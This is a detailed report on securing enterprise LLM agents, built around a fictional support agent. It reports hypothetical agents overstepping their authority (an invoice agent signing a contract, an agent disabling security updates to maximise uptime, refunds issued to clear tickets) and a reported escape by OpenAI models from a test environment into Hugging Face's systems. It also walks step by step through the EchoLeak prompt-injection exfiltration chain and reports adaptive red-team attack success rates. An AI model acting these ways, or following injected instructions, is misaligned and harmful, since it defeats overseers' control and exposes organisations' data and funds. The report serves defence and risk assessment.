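# Enterprise security controls for LLM agents with tools, browsers and data connectors

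## How enterprise agents work and how they are attacked

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts how a text continues, chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal. While a chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, an agent can also look up the order, pay the refund and email a confirmation. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices, search internal documents and answer customers, often giving them the access rights of the employees who would otherwise do the work.

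Conventional business software follows steps its developers defined in advance. In an agent, the model selects each step based on the text accumulated so far, some of which comes from outside the company. Most of what is different about securing agents follows from this.

### The parts of an agent

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and context, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) define the harness in much the same way. The latter also distinguishes it from the environment, the world in which the task takes place.

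A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email or querying a database. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers them. A connector is a standing link that lets an agent read, and sometimes change, data in another system, such as a mailbox or shared drive. Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions. The execution environment is where the agent runs code, such as a laptop or a company server.

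The harness does not necessarily isolate the agent. OpenAI states that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. Its coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses running code can reach. But *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

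### One email, followed through

A fictional distributor's customer support agent reads 1,000 customer emails a day. It can search customer records and a shared drive, check suppliers' websites in a browser, run Python to produce reports, and issue refunds. Kim and colleagues grade agents by flexibility and find that more flexible agents are less secure. This agent is at the flexible end of most of their scales because it takes in arbitrary outside text, chooses its own sequence of steps, and can change things as well as look them up.

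A customer emails to say that a pump arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness builds a prompt from the company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the email, and sends it to the model. The process then follows the loop that Bolin describes for Codex. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In this example, the model first requests a search of the customer records for the order number. Its next requests, in turn, are to fetch the returns policy from the shared drive, open the supplier's page to check whether that batch has a known fault, and call the refund tool for $240. Finally, the model writes a reply to the customer, the harness sends it, and the loop stops.

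The model only produced a line of text naming the refund tool and an amount. Other software, which held the company's credentials, made the payment. A check that does not rely on the model's judgement therefore has to run between the request and the payment, or in the payment system.

By then, the prompt had also become one long text that combined the company's own instructions with a stranger's email, a customer's home address, an internal policy and a web page written by someone at the supplier. All of it influenced the decision to pay.

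### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into content an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply. At the distributor, the hidden line could sit in a customer's email, on a supplier's website or in a document someone saved to the shared drive two years ago, so the attacker needs no account or password.

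Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. David C argues that an LLM cannot separate the two this way because it only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from the sequence of tokens before it, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

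Harnesses label each part of a prompt as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The average probability that the classifier assigned to the reasoning passages being reasoning was 85% when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words.

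The text's style had affected the model more than its label had. In another test, the researchers reworded forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The gardening conversation is a case study of one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Text written like a user's request still registered mainly as the user's when it arrived with a tool's label. The support agent is exposed to this problem whenever it opens a web page, because the page's text also arrives with a tool's label.

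*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) describes a more general limit. A model uses the same table to convert every token into numbers, so the word "refund" starts out identical whoever wrote it. Suppose someone tries to tell whether a piece of text came from a trusted source by looking at the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The error can reach zero only if the two distributions don't overlap.

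The starting representations are certain to overlap because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. For the deeper ones, which also take in context, Pant and colleagues have to assume overlap. The assumption is plausible, but much of the result depends on it. The proof also rules out only perfect accuracy. A TV of 0.98 would leave an average error of 1%, which is less safe than it sounds because attackers choose their own wording and can try again. How often they succeed in practice has to be measured.

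Pant and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run. One example is a payment service that rejects any refund above the price of the order, however an email to the agent is worded.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work, for example through the values it passes to a tool, even when the agent has followed no outside instruction. The support agent could read a false recall notice on a supplier's website and refund every pump in the batch, even though the notice contains no command.

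### The confused deputy

What a manipulated agent can do depends on whose authority it holds. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

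Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart. Hardy favoured using capabilities, where a single reference both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user can then give the compiler only output files that the user is allowed to write to.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because the logs show what appears to be normal activity by a trusted agent.

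Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it specify which authority it is using for each operation. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because this repair isn't possible inside the model, and repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the support agent handling a customer's email should be able to access only that customer's orders and refund no more than that customer paid. An email from an unknown address should not let it access any orders or issue any refunds.

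### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found a flaw that could make Copilot leak this material to an outsider. It named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) goes through the defences that failed. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model, the attacker has no access to the organisation and can only send an employee an email.

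1. The email arrives. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mention AI or Copilot, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets it through. It also covers many everyday subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, which makes it likely to turn up in Copilot's searches.
2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and places them in the same context.
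3. The email's instructions direct the model to take the most sensitive item in that context and attach it to a web address that the attacker controls. They also forbid any mention of the email, so the answer gives no hint of where it came from.
4. Copilot's output filter strips external links, but it recognises only the common way of writing them, and the attacker asks for a less common one. The link points to an image, which a browser fetches by itself. Nobody has to click.
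5. The browser refuses to load images from unapproved domains. A Microsoft Teams service, however, is on the approved list and will fetch other addresses on request. The image request goes to Teams, Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives as part of the address.

The attack only required Copilot to display an answer, so it worked even though Copilot could not send email on its own. A "read-only" assistant is therefore not necessarily harmless.

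Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone exploited it in the wild, and according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore a working demonstration by researchers rather than a breach.

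The fix closed this route, but Microsoft later recorded another command injection flaw in 365 Copilot, *CVE-2026-42824*, that could let an outsider disclose information over a network. Microsoft has fully mitigated that flaw too.

Willison (2025), in a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had already seen simpler versions of the attack in a dozen products, and attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The support agent has all three, because it can look up customer records, reads the thousand emails, and can send data out through its browser or its replies. It can also pay people. Removing any one element would stop this kind of theft, but the agent's job is to read strangers' emails, so the distributor has to restrict what the agent can look up and where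 it can send data.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when everyone involved means well. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise this as a new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules.

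The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. This is usually called specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Similarly, a support agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might issue refunds because they close tickets fastest. It could also misread a request to return one item from an order of twelve and refund all twelve.

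These cases are all invented, so they don't show how often such failures happen. They do show the limits of detecting malicious text as a defence, because they contain none. A cap on refunds applies whether the agent is under attack or has made a mistake. The directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The support agent would probably not meet that standard, because it handles refunds and customer records.

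### Who is responsible for what

Ravia writes that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the EchoLeak attack. Ravia's company sells protection against such flaws and has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft made the repair entirely on its own servers, which is consistent with the claim. How much an enterprise can fix itself depends on who operates which part, and OpenAI distinguishes the arrangements roughly as follows.

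| Arrangement | The enterprise's part | The provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| The enterprise runs the agent | The software and machines the agent runs on, its credentials and its access controls | The model service, and the data it receives and processes |
| The provider runs the agent | Who may use the agent, which data and applications it reaches, what authority it has, when a person must approve | Security of the service and infrastructure, separation between customers, protection of any credentials it stores |
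| The work is split | The connectors and execution environments on its own systems, and the same decisions about access and authority | The components it hosts, often the harness as well as the model |

Anthropic's hosted service is an example of the second arrangement. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, customers define the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. This leaves some important choices to the provider alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach and also put the harness and session log outside it. Customers could not have made that change themselves, and would have had to ask to learn that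 it was needed.

Deployments split between a provider and its customer cause the most trouble. Suppose a provider hosts the support agent's model and harness, while the distributor keeps the customer database and the refund service on its own systems. A malicious email arrives, the provider's harness sends a well-formed refund request, and the distributor's service pays it. OpenAI says that the connector and the refund service remain the distributor's responsibility even though a remote agent made the call, and that whoever deployed the agent is accountable for the outcome. OpenAI is itself a provider, so this is one party's view of how responsibility is divided. It is still a sensible planning assumption for the distributor, because only the distributor can put a limit inside the refund service.

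Without an agreed division of responsibility, each party tends to blame another when something goes wrong. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes the model provider blaming the configuration, the cloud provider blaming the customer and the application team blaming the model. In the framework it wrote to prevent this, CoSAI (2026) warns that such ambiguity delays a resolution and hinders incident response. The distributor would do better to settle before launch who can switch off the refund tool outside working hours, and whether that person needs the provider's help.

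## Finding the agents in use and ranking them by possible damage

The work starts with an inventory, because a company cannot decide who may switch off an agent it doesn't know exists. OpenAI advises security teams to list every agent in pilot or production, along with its accountable owner, business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The list should also show where each harness runs, because that determines who can inspect, repair or stop it. An entry for the distributor's support agent might look like this.

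| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Purpose | Answer customers' emails and settle refund claims |
| Data it can reach | All customer records, the whole shared drive, any web page |
| Actions it can take | Send emails, issue refunds, run Python, open web pages |
| Where the harness runs | On the provider's servers; the customer database and refund service run on the distributor's own |
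| Who can write what it reads | Anyone with an email address, suppliers, every employee who can save to the shared drive |

The rows on data and actions should describe what the agent's credentials and tools allow, which is often more than the job needs. For example, the support agent needs only one returns policy from the shared drive, but if its connector opens the whole drive, its entry should also list the payroll spreadsheet left there. The last row is not on OpenAI's list, though OpenAI tells teams to ask which low-trust inputs can influence an agent's plans.

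Many companies would have trouble with the first row. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

### Agents that nobody approved

Asking managers which agents they run will miss the ones that employees set up for themselves. The best evidence from outside the agent security business covers AI tools in general. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices. A company's administrators can't see what happens inside those accounts. The report also found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". Because that wording includes approved use,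 45% is better read as an upper limit on unapproved use, although Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes all of it as unapproved.

The figures on agents themselves are weaker. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half were highly confident and had still discovered unknown agents. According to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026), the survey had 418 respondents and was commissioned by Token Security, a vendor. Some companies may also have discovered unknown agents because they had started looking properly.

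Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software company AvePoint commissioned, reports that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. This figure is lower, but it answers a different question. Together the surveys suggest that a company should expect to find agents it didn't know about, though they are poor evidence of how many.

TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* reports that unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on LLM platforms (47%), and that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent needs a model and usually some credentials, and both leave traces. The distributor can look for agents by checking which applications have access to its mail and shared drive, which access keys its systems have issued, which devices contact model providers, and which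 AI subscriptions appear in expense claims.

The search might turn up a script that a warehouse planner wrote last year. It reads stock levels, uses a model to decide how much to reorder, and emails purchase orders to suppliers from the planner's own account. The planner may not have broken any rule, because the organisation may not have had one about using AI. In a poll by the professional association ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), only 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy.

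The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with those running, and denying access to any agent not on the register. An unregistered agent then stops working, which gives its owner a reason to come forward. The block only works on systems that check the register, and it would not stop the planner's script, because that script logs in as the planner.

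### Measuring the possible damage

OpenAI compares deployments using three measures. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent, including the systems and data it can get into, what it can do there and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible despite every enforced control. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

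Suppose the distributor lets the support agent issue up to 50 refunds a day without approval, each for at most $200, and the refund service enforces both limits. The $240 refund for the cracked pump would now need an employee's approval. Even an attacker who fully controlled the agent could issue at most 50 × $200 = $10,000 in automatic refunds a day. The total loss depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed, so one that runs from Friday through Sunday could cost $30,000. The service also has to count refunds across all the agent's sessions, because if each email started a new count, an attacker could get past the daily limit by sending more emails.

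The refund limits don't protect the customer records. An agent that has paid no refunds can still search the records and put what it finds into an email or a web address, and nobody can take the data back. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records or disclosing them by another permitted route. The support agent could disclose them through its browser.

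To limit how many customer records the agent can disclose, the distributor has to restrict what the agent reads as well as what it sends. If the search tool returned only the record of the customer whose email the agent was answering, each email could expose at most one record, and a day's 1,000 emails at most 1,000. Without that restriction, a single email could expose every customer's record.

An agent's blast radius can be larger than its maximum completed effect. If an employee has to approve refunds above $200, a fraudulent $3,000 refund is outside the maximum completed effect, because the agent can't complete it alone. It is still part of the blast radius, since the employee might approve it.

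The support agent's rank should depend on the worst effect it could complete, which is copying the customer database to an outsider's server, rather than on the $10,000 a day it could lose in refunds. The planner's script also belongs near the top because it has no spending limit and no one sees its orders before the supplier does, even though it is only a few dozen lines long and nobody thinks of it as an agent. This ranking doesn't account for how likely the harm is, so a low-ranked agent may still fail more often than a high-ranked one.

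### Two quick tests and their gaps

Working through these measures takes time, and a company that has just found forty agents needs a faster way to sort them. It can check each agent for the "lethal trifecta" that made EchoLeak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that vendors usually fixed products with this weakness by blocking the route for sending data out.

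The test has to cover all of an agent's tools together. Employees who connect tools through MCP can assemble the trifecta from tools that each look harmless, and the vendors of those tools cannot prevent it. A single MCP server can also supply the whole trifecta. GitHub's official server could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, and could also open private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the repositories' contents.

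The trifecta detects only the risk of data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection*. If the distributor removed the support agent's access to private data but kept its access to emails and the refund tool, the agent would pass the trifecta test, yet a stranger could still persuade it to issue a refund. Companies can also wrongly conclude that an agent has no way to send data out, when EchoLeak needed only an image in an answer to do so.

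Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its developers can let it read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), keep it in a test environment without real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (removing C).

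The distributor can't remove A because the support agent's job is to read strangers' emails, and it can't remove B because the agent needs to look up orders. It can only remove C, by having a person check every reply and refund. At one minute each, checking 1,000 replies a day would take almost 17 hours, and people who do this all day start approving without reading. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that the rule fits background processes poorly.

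Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on what a company counts as sensitive. A team that reads B as "private data" would conclude that the refund tool satisfies the rule.

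The rule is also about attacks, and Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access and change production systems. It satisfies the rule because its developers filter out untrustworthy data, but an ordinary error could still take a system down. An agent that fails either test needs a closer look, but even one that passes both may be able to do serious damage.

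### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance sort the risks into five classes in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026).

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity |
| Design and configuration | Nobody vets a third-party component, the system checks permissions only at start-up, or agents lack separation from one another |
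| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a harmful way, misleads its operators or obeys an attacker |
| Structural | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others that rely on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component or decision caused an outcome |

One of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the distributor's deployment. In it, an agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent still relies on stored permission decisions, so it can call sensitive account functions that should require a new check for every request. The agent is also poorly isolated from neighbouring agents, so the attacker then reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

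The quick tests would probably have missed this flaw, because they cover what an agent can read and do, and the problem was that the system checked permissions at the wrong time. An inventory entry for the ticket agent might not have mentioned refunds either, since other agents paid them. The reachable surface has to include the systems an attacker could get to from the agent, as well as the agent's own tools.

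### How far to deploy

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because, they argue, security tools and standards for agents are immature, rules written for human staff don't always transfer to agents, and the five kinds of risk can combine in ways that are hard to predict or contain. Until this improves, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including getting rid of low-value processes.

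OpenAI also recommends starting with a clear purpose and limited access, but supports giving agents more to do as teams gather evidence that the limits work. Before each expansion, security teams should know what new authority the agent will get, confirm that someone has approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery are still adequate. OpenAI argues that controls outside the model can contain the effects of a mistaken or manipulated agent, and that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits when companies use more of them.

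The two positions are closer than the word "only" suggests. The agencies' guidance also recommends expanding agents' access and autonomy in phases and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Such approval would hardly be needed if agents were never in a position to take those actions. In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The advice followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The statement comes from only one of the six agencies, and it refers readers to the May guidance.

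OpenAI's approach depends on showing that controls work, but the agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Both can be right about different controls. The distributor can test its refund limit like any other software, by requesting a 51st refund and checking that the service rejects it. It has no comparable test for whether the model will resist the next malicious email. Giving an agent more autonomy is therefore easier to justify when the limit on damage is outside the model.

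Comments to the US government support parts of both positions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) covers the responses that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received on agent security. Commenters widely agreed that agents pose novel threats, that concerns about these threats hold back adoption, and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they show where the field agrees but don't measure how large the risk is.

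Most companies fall somewhere in between. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks on their own but have people review riskier actions, while 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. The rest may have policies about what their agents should do, but OpenAI's argument for expansion depends on enforced limits.

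A company that refuses to deploy an agent loses the work it would have done, and employees may turn to tools the company can't see. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Both figures seem to come from technology vendors' surveys, and they cover AI tools of every kind. They show that some workers ignore bans, but only a comparison between companies with and without bans could show whether bans increase unapproved use. For the same reason, it's unclear whether blocking AI browsers would increase it. Still, when a support worker pastes customer emails into a personal chatbot account, the distributor can't enforce a refund limit there or read a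 log.

### Approving, restricting or rejecting a deployment

A deployment is ready for approval when a named person owns it, its inventory entry is complete, and the company could absorb the most damage the agent could do. The controls that limit this damage should be tested and should work even if the model does exactly what an attacker wants. Someone also has to be able to stop the agent and revoke its access. For financial losses, the company can set the largest acceptable amount in advance. The distributor's current limits are acceptable if it can tolerate a loss of $30,000 and checks refunds at least every three days.

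Restriction suits an agent that does useful work but has one or two effects that no control limits. The company can remove the tool that causes the effect, narrow the data the agent can reach, or require approval for that action alone. For example, the distributor could approve the support agent's automatic refunds today, but should withhold access to customer records until the search tool returns only the current customer's record and the browser opens only a short list of suppliers' sites. Until then, employees can look up the orders.

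A company should reject a deployment if it could cause severe or irreversible harm and the only safeguard is the model's judgement. It should also reject an agent that nobody will take responsibility for or that nobody can stop. If a provider won't explain which controls it operates, the company can't count those controls when it estimates how much damage the agent could do.

Each decision covers only the agent as it was when reviewed. Any new tool, data source or feature requires a new decision. So does raising the refund cap from $200 to $500, because that would increase the daily bound to $25,000. Where possible, a rejection should come with an alternative. The warehouse planner will still need to reorder stock, and an approved tool that drafts purchase orders for someone else to send is probably the best way to keep the planner from going back to the old script.

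## How often prompt injection still succeeds

The limits on the support agent determine how much damage a successful attack can do, but how often attacks succeed depends largely on the model and the filters around it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal within a stated number of attempts. In 2026 Anthropic published rates for a single model, Claude Opus 5, that ranged from 0% to 91% because the tests gave the attacker very different chances.

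### How developers test models

In the simplest test, testers take a fixed set of injections that have worked before, plant each one in something the agent will read, and count how many succeed. Anyone can repeat the test on the next model and compare the results. But a developer can train a model to resist those particular attacks, and a real attacker whose first email fails will write a different one.

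Anthropic warns that fixed test sets "can provide a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences. An adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack. The security firm Gray Swan sells an automated adaptive attacker called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and human ideas. In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against the newest models. Because Shade has adapted to the scenarios but not to the newest models, these tests leave out part of what a determined attacker could do.

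Testers who repeat attacks also have to choose between reporting the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure is usually much higher, and it matters more when a single success is enough to lose the customer database.

Public competitions and bounties bring in people with their own ideas for attacks. Gray Swan runs competitions in which participants attack leading models, and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. A bounty pays outsiders to attack one developer's latest model. Anthropic reported bounty results for earlier models, but in July it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5.

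### How developers harden them

Developers make models more resistant to prompt injection mainly through adversarial training. They plant injections in practice tasks and train the model to finish the user's task and ignore the planted instructions. This makes attacks that resemble the training examples less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to wording that was not in the training data.

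An input classifier is a separate filter that inspects content before the agent acts on it. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which check tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also have a mode that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

Prompt injection classifiers can miss attacks or flag legitimate messages. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because the email seemed to address a human reader. False alarms are a particular problem for the support agent, because customers' emails are full of instructions from strangers that the distributor wants the agent to act on, such as "Please cancel the second pump and refund my card."

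### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic publishes its prompt injection test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

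The last two figures equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, so the figures are probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If so, all 200 attempts failed in each of three scenarios, even though a first attempt succeeded more than one time in six on average.

Later models did much better in computer use but worse in some coding tests. The table combines results from Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September). All the models used extended thinking.

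| Model | Test | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% of attempts, 81 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |
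| Opus 5 | Coding, newest Shade attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, newest Shade attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |

The browser tests used the probes and the check on outgoing actions as safeguards, while the coding tests used only the probes. In the coding tests, the probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

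Anthropic calls the newest Shade test a highly permissive threat model. The attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and they risk detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to use 91% as a forecast. The result is still informative because Opus 5 had looked robust in the same 40 scenarios against an older version of Shade, which succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks.

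### Fallback models

Some of these rates partly reflect the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a request that might help with hacking, the service can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. The September tests included this fallback because customers encounter it too.

In the newest Shade test, the classifier sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8 instead. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is much more robust than the 56.87% implies. But the classifier doesn't pick requests at random, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker or of a different kind.

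A customer's exposure to prompt injection depends on which model answers the request. For Opus 5, the older Shade attacker's success rate was 0.56% in July's card and 2.68% in September's. Opus 4.8, the weaker of the two models in July, answered 57% of the requests in the September test. Fallback to another model should matter less for the support agent, since in Gray Swan's benchmark it affected under 10% of Fable 5.1's runs that involved ordinary tools. The distributor should still ask which models can answer its agent's requests, and log which one did.

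### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark lets readers compare developers. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, and each attack is designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan takes the attacks from its competitions, removes duplicates and keeps those that work on many models. The main metric is the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

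In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%. By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%. The additional attacks are the most likely reason for the increase, although the September test also included fallbacks.

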